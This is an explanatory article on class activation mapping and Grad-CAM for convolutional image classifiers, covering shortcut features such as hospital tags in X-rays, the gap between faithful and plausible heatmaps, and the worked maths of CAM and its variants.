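# Class Activation Mapping and its limits for revealing shortcut features in convolutional networks

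## What are class activation maps for, and what is a shortcut?

Class activation mapping shows which parts of an image a neural network uses as evidence for a label. It applies to convolutional networks, a family of image classifiers that long dominated computer vision and remains common in medical imaging. It produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is typically red where a region adds most to the score for a class such as "pneumonia" and blue where it adds little. The original method (CAM) dates from 2015. A generalisation, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), works on most convolutional networks without changes to their design, and other variants have followed. All are attribution methods, which score each pixel or region by its importance to the network's output.

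One of the main uses of these maps is to check why a network labels images correctly. It may have learned to recognise the disease or object in question, or something else that tends to appear in the same pictures. How much a heatmap can reveal about this depends on how the network computes a label from pixels.

### From pixels to a class score

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A convolutional network slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, a 3 × 3 filter multiplies the nine pixel values under it by its nine weights, adds the products and a constant, and writes the sum into the matching cell of a new grid. The network usually then sets negative sums to zero. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives high values at edges where the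 image changes from dark to bright, left to right. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, it responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs.

A layer contains many filters, each of which produces one feature map. The next layer's filters take all of these maps as input, so they can combine edges into corners and textures, which later layers can combine into larger structures. Training sets the filters' weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's error on labelled images. The label in an ordinary classification dataset gives the diagnosis but not its location, so a feature in the corner of the picture is as useful in training as one in the lung if it reduces the error equally well.

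Most networks shrink the grid from layer to layer. Either the filter moves two cells at a time, or a pooling step replaces each small block of cells with its largest or average value. ResNet-50, a widely used network with fifty layers, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells by its last convolutional layer, while the number of feature maps grows to 2,048. A heatmap from that layer therefore has 49 values, and stretching them to the size of the image produces the smooth contours seen on the screen.

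A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. For a 3 × 3 filter in the first layer, the field is 3 × 3 pixels. A cell in a second such layer takes in a 3 × 3 block of first-layer cells, which together cover 5 × 5 pixels. In general, a layer whose filters are $k$ cells wide adds $(k-1) \times d$ pixels to the width of the field, where $d$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the layer below. Each shrinking step increases $d$, so the field grows quickly. In the last layer of ResNet-50 it is more than 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have the most influence, but a cell over the lung can in principle carry information from the corner of the picture. The heatmap shows only the cell's position, not the area of the image that influenced it.

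At the end of the network, many designs apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its average over all positions. In ResNet-50 this leaves 2,048 numbers. Each class has its own set of output weights, and the class score (also called the logit) is the sum of the averages, each multiplied by its weight, plus a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores $s$ into probabilities:

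$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A score of 2 for "sick" and 0 for "healthy" gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Averaging the feature maps discards all information about position, so the score alone doesn't show where the evidence was. A class activation map recovers the positions by applying the class's output weights to the feature maps before averaging.

### Shortcuts and dataset artifacts

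In an invented example, researchers train a classifier for a lung disease on 10,000 chest X-rays, half from each of two hospitals. Hospital A is a referral centre, and 90% of its patients in the dataset have the disease. Hospital B does routine check-ups, and 10% of its patients have it. Technicians at hospital A place a small metal tag in the corner of every image, while hospital B uses no tags. A network that labels an image "sick" whenever it detects the tag, and "healthy" otherwise, will be right on 9,000 of the 10,000 images without using the lungs.

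The tag is a dataset artifact, meaning a trace of data collection or processing that appears in the images and differs between the classes. It can serve as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no lasting connection with what the label means. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) uses it in much the same sense for medical imaging, with scanner identity and acquisition artifacts among its examples. Some shortcuts are not artifacts of collection or processing. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass because cows eat grass, and a network that detects grass instead of cows is using a shortcut.

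The standard safeguard against bad learning is a held-out test, in which researchers set aside a random part of the images, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part they set aside. This catches a network that has only memorised its training images. It does not catch one that relies on the tag, because a random split puts tags on sick and healthy patients in the same proportions on both sides. If the researchers hold out 2,000 images, the tag rule will be right on about 1,800 of them, the same score as a network that reads only the lungs with 90% accuracy. A network that uses the tag when the lungs are ambiguous may well score higher than one that reads only the lungs, and researchers relying on the test would then choose the wrong model. The problem appears only at a third hospital that has no tags. The tag rule labels every patient there healthy, so if half of them are sick, it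 is right half the time.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small example in 2020. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance when shape and position were no longer linked, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, as the moons were smaller), and Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on images of the same kind can distinguish them. Their network was fully connected, not convolutional. They note that convolution would have prevented this particular shortcut, but convolution does not prevent shortcuts in general.

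Later work has found the same pattern in medical images. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 features of patients, devices and imaging protocols in a set of breast MRI scans, then split the data so that the strength of the scanner's magnet or the orientation of the image correlated with the diagnosis. Networks trained on these splits reached high validation accuracy but failed on test data without the bias. A shortcut can also be a diffuse feature, such as a tint. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of tissue images that look pinkish from one hospital and purplish from another. If one hospital mostly screens healthy people and the other mostly treats cancer, colour predicts the diagnosis, and a test split from the same two hospitals will probably not reveal the shortcut.

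The obvious remedy is to test on data from another source, but studies often don't do this. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies that applied explanation methods to dental and jaw images. Only two tested their model on an independent dataset from another institution or region.

### The warning and the all-clear

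Heatmaps seem to offer a way to check a model when there is no third hospital to test it on. A researcher can take one X-ray of a sick patient, compute the map for "sick", and see where the colour falls. The hope is that colour on the tag makes the model suspect, while colour on the lesion shows that it is sound. The idea that a map can show a model is sound is easy to find in current research. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, a 2026 paper on blood-cell images, presents its Grad-CAM maps as a way to verify that the model uses biologically relevant features such as the shape of the nucleus, "rather than spurious artifacts or background".

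These two inferences are not equally strong. Colour on the tag suggests that the model is suspect (the warning), and colour on the lesion suggests that it is sound (the all-clear). The warning requires only that the tag has some influence on the score. One image can be enough to raise the suspicion, and the researcher can easily test it by covering the tag and running the image again. If the heatmap was misleading and the tag has no influence, the researcher has only wasted a check.

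The all-clear depends on a much stronger claim, that nothing outside the lesion has an important influence on the score, even in the many images whose maps nobody has inspected. A network may well use the lesion and the tag together. A map may also land on the lesion for reasons unrelated to the decision. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations (2026)*, a study of heatmaps for a transformer (a different type of network) on breast MRI, lists image structure, preprocessing and the model's built-in tendencies as possible causes. If the all-clear is wrong, nothing prompts a further check, and the model goes into use with its shortcut intact.

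A heatmap is faithful if it shows what the network used, and plausible if it looks right to a human viewer, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it. They also argued that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

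In the tag example, the network relies on the tag. A map that highlights the tag is faithful but implausible, and it is the most useful result for a researcher because it exposes the shortcut. A map that highlights the lesion is plausible but unfaithful, and it is the one most likely to get the model approved. A radiologist who agrees that the highlighted lesion is diseased has confirmed where the disease is, but has learned little about how the network makes its prediction.

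Measuring a map's overlap with a lesion outline is more precise than asking a radiologist, but it still only assesses whether the map is plausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, classifies overlap this way. It defines a plausible map for pneumonia as one that highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease, and it treats agreement with the model's internal workings as a separate criterion, fidelity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for tissue images. According to that paper, evidence that a region influences the prediction has to come from an intervention, such as covering the tumour region that Grad-CAM highlights and checking whether the prediction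 gets worse.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured both properties on the same networks. They trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, once normally and once with an extra training objective that encourages consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image is flipped or cropped. The extra objective raised the share of cases in which the map's hottest pixel fell inside the tumour outline from 27% to 36%, and the share of total heat inside the outline from 11% to 18%.

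Three tests of faithfulness did not show a matching improvement. One restores pixels to a blank image, starting with the hottest on the map, and tracks how the predicted probability rises. Its score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. Another deletes pixels in the same order, and its score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better). A third removes whole regions and gave 0.57 for both networks. The changes in the first two tests are no larger than the variation between the study's five data splits, and such tests depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, so the results do not show that faithfulness stayed the same either. They do show that the better overlap alone was not good evidence of a more faithful map.

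The results for pituitary tumours are more striking. Both networks classified more than 94% of these tumours correctly, yet the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. The networks may have used something other than the tumour. This is plausible because earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset is predictable from information outside the tumour, including the choice of slice. Alternatively, Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong region. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is correct, and the maps alone are not enough to tell.

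Grad-CAM is still routine in medical imaging research. It accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods in the dental review. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and found Grad-CAM to be the most common method, with 20 of 101 uses. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) found it in 31 of the 47 studies that used any explanation method. Many studies use no explanation method. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used one, though Grad-CAM was again among the most common choices.

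Researchers mostly check whether the maps look plausible. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 371 studies, published up to December 2024, that used explanation methods of all kinds. Of the 193 that reported some validation of their explanations, 104 relied on experts or users and 10 on quantitative metrics. In the dental review, Al-Hammad and colleagues found that 56 of the 61 studies checked in some way whether the explanation pointed to a sensible place, usually by eye, but none tested whether it was faithful.

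## How is a class activation map computed?

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps for networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single layer of output weights. The map comes from the same sum that produces the class score, taken in a different order.

### Splitting the score by position

Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight of that feature map for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues first add up each feature map over all positions, then weight the totals to get the class score:

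$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Each weight is the same at every position, so it can move inside the sum over positions. The order of addition makes no difference to the result, and grouping the terms by position instead of by feature map gives

$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{x,y} w_k^c f_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

Here $M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$ is the class activation map. Its values add up exactly to the score for the class, so each value is one cell's contribution, which lowers the score if it is negative.

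This derivation takes two liberties. The text of the paper describes the pooling as an average, but the formula uses a sum. It also leaves out the constant that most networks add to each class score. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, write the score with both in place. For a grid of 7 × 7 cells it becomes

$$S_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y) + b_c$$

The factor of 1/49 is the same for every cell and every class, so it does not affect the heatmap's pattern. The constant $b_c$ has no position, so a heatmap cannot show it. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification accuracy. In a network that keeps the constant, the map accounts for everything in the score except $b_c$. Since $b_c$ is the same for every image, it can make the network favour a common class but cannot reflect whether an image contains a hospital tag.

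A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a network has two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid and two classes, "boat" and "car", and that for one photograph the feature maps are

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each adds up to 4. "Boat" has weights of 0.5 and 1, so its score is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 6. "Car" has weights of 1 and −0.5, so its score is 4 − 2 = 2. Applying the same weights cell by cell gives the two maps:

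$$M_{\text{boat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{car}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cells of the first add up to 6 and those of the second to 2, as they should.

A map depends on the class only through the weights, so one run of the network is enough to compute a map for every class. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below. In an example from MathWorks' programming tutorial *Deep Learning Visualizations* (2019), a network correctly labels a coffee mug but also gives a high score to its second choice, "iPod". The map for "iPod" shows which parts of the image that score comes from. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites the single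 run as an advantage over methods that also need a backward pass through the network to compute gradients.

### From the grid to a coloured picture

Software stretches the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. Before converting the values to colours, it usually rescales each map separately, because the range of values varies greatly from image to image. In the example, the highest value is 2 on the boat map and 4 on the car map, but both appear in the same dark red. Red therefore marks the highest values within a map and does not show how strong the evidence is. Even a map for a class with a very low score will normally have a red area.

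There are two common ways to rescale the map. One divides the values by the maximum and usually ignores negative values. The other, min–max scaling, shifts the map so its lowest value is zero, then divides by the new maximum. On the car map, min–max scaling turns 4 into 1, −0.5 into 0.1 and −1 into 0, which is harmless. But if the lowest cell were −11 instead of −1, the two cells at −0.5 would become 0.7, well into the warm colours, even though they count against "car".

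Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found this problem in real maps. The lowest value was negative in most cases, and in a fair number of images it was so low that min–max scaling brightened almost the whole picture. Dividing by the maximum instead avoided this, though the average improvement was modest. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CAM's score for locating objects rose from 62.4 to 63.5. A researcher looking at a single X-ray may still have one of the badly affected images, even though the average effect is small.

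Software packages differ in these choices. Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, an official code example for the later method, converts the map to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and lays the colours over the photograph. MathWorks' code also sets every value below 0.2 to zero after scaling. This makes the picture cleaner but can hide a lot of evidence. If one cell contributes 10 to the score and twenty others contribute 1.5 each, the twenty disappear from the map even though together they contribute three times as much as the one. MONAI, a medical imaging library, by default maps the highest value to 0 and the lowest to 1. Its documentation warns that this flips the magnitudes, but anyone who misses the warning may read the map backwards.

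### One class or the difference between two

Even with perfect scaling, a bright cell on the boat map is not necessarily a reason for choosing "boat" over "car". Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number $a$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^a$, which cancels. In the example, the probability of "boat" follows from the difference of 4 alone: it is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.982. The map of that difference is

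$$M_{\text{boat}} - M_{\text{car}} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left cell is one of the two brightest on the boat map, yet it adds 2 more to the car score than to the boat score. Setting both feature maps to zero in that cell lowers the boat score from 6 to 4 and the car score from 2 to −2, so the probability of "boat" rises to about 0.998.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove more generally that adding any one grid of numbers to the maps of all classes leaves every probability unchanged, so very different sets of maps can belong to the same prediction. Oh and Noh show how this can arise from the output weights. If the weight of one feature map increases by the same amount for every class, all scores shift equally and the probabilities do not change, but each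 class's map gets brighter wherever that feature map is active. In the example, adding 1 to both weights of $f_1$ changes the top-left cell of the boat map from 2 to 6, and subtracting 1 changes it to −2. All three versions of the network give identical probabilities for every image, although that cell is by far the hottest in one version and the coldest in another.

This matters when a researcher uses a map to rule out a shortcut. In the invented X-ray classifier from the previous section, the feature map that detects the metal tag might have a weight of 0 for "sick" and −3 for "healthy". The tag then adds nothing to the map for "sick", which may show colour only on the lungs. But the tag still pushes the network towards "sick", because it lowers the score for "healthy", the only other class. A researcher would see this in the map for "healthy" or in the difference between the two maps.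 The problem does not arise in two-class networks with a single output, which are also common, because the map of that output is already a contrast between the classes, as Setpal and Liu note.

There is some reason to think that trained two-class networks are usually less lopsided than this. The standard training objective depends only on the probabilities, so in plain gradient descent the updates to one feature map's weights add up to zero across the classes, and the average of those weights does not change. If the average started near zero, the map for a class is close to that map minus the average map over all classes. With two classes, this would make the boat map half the difference map, and the top-left cell could not have the wrong sign. Adam, a popular training method that rescales each update, does not guarantee that the average stays fixed.

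With 1,000 classes, comparing a class with the average is also a poor substitute for comparing it with the closest alternative. A feature such as shiny metal may distinguish both boats and cars from the other 998 classes. It will then be bright on the boat map even if it raises the score for "car" more than the score for "boat".

The direct remedy is to map the difference. Setpal and Liu call the result a ContrastiveCAM and show that these maps determine the probability exactly, for a network without the constants $b_c$:

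$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\sum_{x,y}\left[M_c(x,y) - M_j(x,y)\right]\right)}$$

The subtraction removes any grid common to all classes. If a cell is zero in every difference map for class $c$, it has no effect on the probability of that class. The cell may still depend on pixels elsewhere in the image because its receptive field is wide. Setpal and Liu build their version on HiResCAM, a successor of CAM, but the subtraction works the same way on the original maps for a network with global average pooling and one output layer.

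A network with 1,000 classes has 999 such differences for each class, which is too many to look at. Setpal and Liu also offer a single summary map, which subtracts the average of all classes' maps. A cell can be zero in this summary and still matter if it raises the class's score relative to one rival and lowers it relative to another. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies the idea to Grad-CAM and subtracts either the mean of the other scores or a smooth function of them that gives the highest score the most weight. The second option seems better suited to explaining why the network predicted one class rather than its closest rival.

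Gradient-based methods can also start from the probability instead of the score. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented this approach, with some corrections, and found that it gives a more relevant contrastive explanation. With two classes, this is because a small change affects the probability of "boat" by its effect on the difference between the scores, multiplied by $p_{\text{boat}} \times p_{\text{car}}$. That factor is the same for every cell, so for a network like the one in the example, the result is the difference map again.

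Oh and Noh keep the trained network but add a second output layer, in which every class has its own yes-or-no classifier, and compute the maps from that layer. To test the maps, they multiplied each image by its map and measured the drop in the network's confidence. For CAM on bird photographs with a ResNet-50, the average drop shrank from 44% to 14%, but for car photographs with the older network VGG-16 it grew from 31% to 44%. A more basic problem for detecting shortcuts is that the original output layer still makes the predictions, while the map describes the weights of the new one. The original layer could rely on a tag that the new layer doesn't use.

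### Rebuilding networks to locate objects

Zhou and colleagues presented their maps mainly as a way to locate objects without needing boxes drawn around them for training, a task called weakly supervised object localisation. They tested the maps on ILSVRC, an annual competition that used 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Zhou and colleagues used three networks, two of which, AlexNet and VGGnet, could not produce a map unmodified. Both end in several fully connected layers, which mix information from all positions and apply non-linear steps in between, so their scores cannot be split into one term per cell with a single weight for each feature map. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers. GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling, but its last grid had only 7 × 7 cells, so they removed its final convolutional layers to get a finer one. The resulting grids had 13 × 13 cells for AlexNet and 14 × 14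 for the other two. They then added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a new output layer to each network, and trained the networks further on 1.3 million images.

This change reduced accuracy, by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases according to Zhou and colleagues. That estimate fits the top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. Top-5 error rose by 0.8 points for VGGnet and 1.9 for GoogLeNet, while top-1 error, which counts only the single best guess, rose by 2.2 and 3.1 points. AlexNet's top-1 error rose the most, by 8.5 points, but adding two convolutional layers reduced the rise to 2.3.

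For someone checking an existing model, retraining is a bigger problem than the loss of accuracy, because the rebuilt network may have learned different features. The map describes the rebuilt network, so a map that shows no shortcut is weak evidence about the original. Networks such as ResNet-50 avoid this problem because they already end in global average pooling followed by a single fully connected layer, and Grad-CAM later removed the need to rebuild most other networks.

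To turn a map into a box, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum, took the largest connected region, and drew the smallest box around it. They repeated this for the five classes with the highest scores. In the top-5 localisation test, an image counts as correct if at least one of the five guesses has the right class and a box that matches the true one. Two boxes usually count as a match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover together.

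The results on the competition's test set were as follows:

| Method | Boxes used in training? | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the score for each pixel | No | 46.4% |
| CAM on rebuilt GoogLeNet, 20% rule | No | 42.9% |
| CAM on rebuilt GoogLeNet, adjusted boxes | No | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

The paper's main comparison is between a 37.1% error for CAM and 34.2% for a network trained with boxes. The small gap depends on how the five guesses are used and which networks are compared. The 37.1% comes from using a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and one loose box for the third. The plain rule gives 42.9%. The comparison also sets a newer network against an older one, and GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of only 26.7%, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. CAM's result was still striking for a network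 trained without boxes.

They also compared average pooling with max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature map. In the boat example, the highest value of $f_2$ is 2. Raising one of its cells from 1 to 1.9 would change the average but not the maximum, so max pooling doesn't reward the network for detecting more of the object once it has found the best part. On the validation images, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling, while classification accuracy was nearly the same. The difference fits this explanation, although it is small and comes from one architecture. Average pooling also rewards the network for detecting evidence outside the object. If water helps to identify boats, each cell that responds to water raises the average too.

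### Finding objects and finding evidence

These experiments measure whether a map covers the object. Like overlap with a lesion outline, that does not establish what the network relies on.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) give the example of ducks in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. Pictures of ducks usually show water but often not the duck's feet, so water can be stronger evidence for "duck" than feet are. A map that correctly ranks every part of the image by its evidence will then put the water above the feet. No threshold can turn this map into an outline of the duck, because any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

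A map can also locate objects well for reasons unrelated to the network. Choe and colleagues tested using the same blob in the centre of every picture as the map. With the class given and the best threshold chosen for each method, the blob located 52.5% of ImageNet objects and CAM located 63.5%. Much of the apparent success at localisation comes from photographers putting their subject in the middle. The study also compared CAM with five later methods designed to cover more of the object. When all of them received the same amount of tuning, the best improved on CAM by only 0.3 points on ImageNet.

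Localisation has improved since then, but in a way that makes it less relevant to explanation. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) reports a top-5 localisation accuracy of 75.6% on ImageNet, against 54.9% for CAM on VGG-16. The system adds two small branches to a vision transformer with fixed weights, one to name the object and one to locate it. Separating these tasks helps because a classifier needs only the most distinctive parts of an object, whereas a box has to cover all of it. But the location map is then no longer a breakdown of the class score, so even a perfect outline would not show what the classifier used.

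Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers for ten types of scene on the network's pooled features and compared the maps with 4,675 fully annotated pictures. The highlighted regions often coincided with objects typical of the scene. In another experiment, they cropped bird photographs to the box from the map and retrained the species classifier on the crops. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% for crops based on hand-drawn boxes, so the highlighted regions evidently contained useful information about the species. But the scene comparison measures whether the maps are plausible, and the second bird classifier learned from the crops, so neither experiment shows how much the original classifier depended on the background.

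Setpal and Liu give an example of a network that depended heavily on the background. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs waterbirds with water and land birds with land. When the backgrounds were swapped, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. HiResCAM maps attributed an average of 46% of the prediction score to the area outside the bird. Such maps are poor by the standards of localisation, but they are consistent with the network's reliance on the background.

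## Can Grad-CAM and its successors highlight regions the network ignores?

Grad-CAM can highlight regions that have no influence on the prediction and leave out regions that do. Whether this happens depends largely on the network's final layers. For networks like ResNet-50, which end in global average pooling and a single output layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from negative values. For other networks, it averages gradients across the image, which can hide differences between regions.

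### From gradients to a map

CAM takes its weights from the output layer, so it needs a network with exactly one weight per feature map and class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues removed this requirement in *Grad-CAM* (2016) by measuring the weights instead. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a class. For every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer, compute the gradient of the class score, which is how fast the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. One backward pass through the later layers gives all the gradients.
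2. Average the gradients over all the cells of each feature map. This average is the feature map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU.

With $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid, and the notation of the previous section for everything else, the weights and the map are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\right)$$

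Grad-CAM can start from any output with a gradient, not only a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for the words of image captions and for answers to questions about pictures.

For a network that ends in global average pooling and one output layer, it is easy to show that this is CAM again. The class score there is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages, so raising one cell of feature map $k$ by a small amount raises the average by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w_k^c/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell, and so is its average. Putting this weight into the formula for the map gives

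$$L_c(x,y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{Z}\,M_c(x,y)\right)$$

Rescaling the map in software removes the factor of $1/Z$, so the ReLU is the only remaining difference. In the boat and car example, the CAM map for "car" had a value of 4 in one cell and negative values in the other three. Grad-CAM keeps the 4 and sets the negative values to zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only features that raise the class score, because negative cells often belong to some other object in the picture. Without it, the error in their top-1 localisation test rose from 60% to 75%. But the ReLU can also hide shortcuts. In the previous section's X-ray example, the metal tag added nothing to the score for "sick" but lowered the score for "healthy". The CAM map for "healthy" has a strongly negative cell at the tag, which the ReLU erases, so neither Grad-CAM map shows the tag. To see such evidence,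 a researcher has to produce a separate map, for which Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging. This map shows the regions that count against a class.

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM (a top-5 error of 46.4% against 45.1%), without the rebuilding that CAM requires, which lowers the network's accuracy.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful. They covered patches of each image, recorded how much the score fell, and compared the patches' ranking by that drop with their ranking in the heatmap. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.21 for CAM, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM may be more faithful than the existing methods, as they concluded, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak, even for an imperfect test like this one.

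### What averaging hides

Averaging the gradients loses no information when they are equal across the grid, as they are with global average pooling. But in VGG-16 and similar networks, the last grid feeds into a fully connected layer with separate weights for every cell of every feature map, so the network can use a feature in one place and ignore it in another.

Suppose a filter responds to metal, and an X-ray shows a hospital tag in the corner and a necklace clasp at the neck. The filter's feature map has two cells, one for each object, with activations of [3, 3]. The network has one output layer, with a weight of 2 for the corner and 0 for the neck, and these weights are also the gradients. The score is 2 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 6, all of it from the tag. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by the average gradient, which is 1, so its map is [3, 3]. The map highlights the clasp as strongly as the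 tag, although changing the clasp's activation would not affect the score.

Now suppose the activations are [3, 1] and the gradients are [2, −2]. The score is 6 − 2 = 4, and the tag contributes 6 to it. But the average gradient is zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. This is the worse of the two errors for someone looking for shortcuts, because a blank corner suggests that the network ignores the tag.

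Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed skipping the average. HiResCAM multiplies each cell's activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y)$$

This gives [6, 0] in the first example and [6, −2] in the second, which are the cells' true contributions.

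*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes the same flaw as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that an input with no effect on the output get no credit. Grad-CAM can violate this axiom whenever gradients vary across the grid, as it does with the clasp. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) finds that the values of a Grad-CAM map need not add up to the score, again because of the averaging step. In the second example, they add up to 0 instead of 4. In the first example, the total is correct (3 + 3 = 6) but the map is still wrong, so a method that only repairs the total does not solve the problem.

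Gradients at single cells can be noisy, especially when several layers follow, and averaging smooths out the noise. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still describes Grad-CAM as a standard baseline and mentions SSG-CAM, a recent compromise that smooths the gradients with a Gaussian kernel (a local weighted average).

### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Many variants of Grad-CAM have appeared since 2016, and most change only how they compute the weights. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that nearly all the variants they examined still use a single weight for a whole feature map.

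| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Can the weight differ between cells? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients | No |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more weight on cells with high activations | No |
| Score-CAM | Change in the score when the feature map serves as a mask on the image | No |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the score when the feature map is set to zero | No |
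| Eigen-CAM | First principal component of the feature maps, regardless of class | No |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at each cell | Yes |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each cell | Yes |

XGrad-CAM is designed to make the map's values add up to the score. In the second example, its weight is (3 × 2 + 1 × (−2)) / (3 + 1) = 1, up to a constant factor, so the map is [3, 1]. The total of 4 is now correct and the tag is visible, but the second cell is positive even though it lowers the score by 2. In the first example, XGrad-CAM gives [3, 3], the same as Grad-CAM.

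Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Both measure how the network's output changes when they alter the image or the feature maps, which is more direct evidence. This takes a lot of computation, because the network must run an extra time for every feature map, or 2,048 times for ResNet-50. Yet each run yields only one number for the whole feature map. In the first example, setting the feature map to zero removes the entire score, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of 1 and again produces [3, 3]. The measurement correctly shows that the feature map matters, but the method then applies that weight to every cell where the feature map is active.

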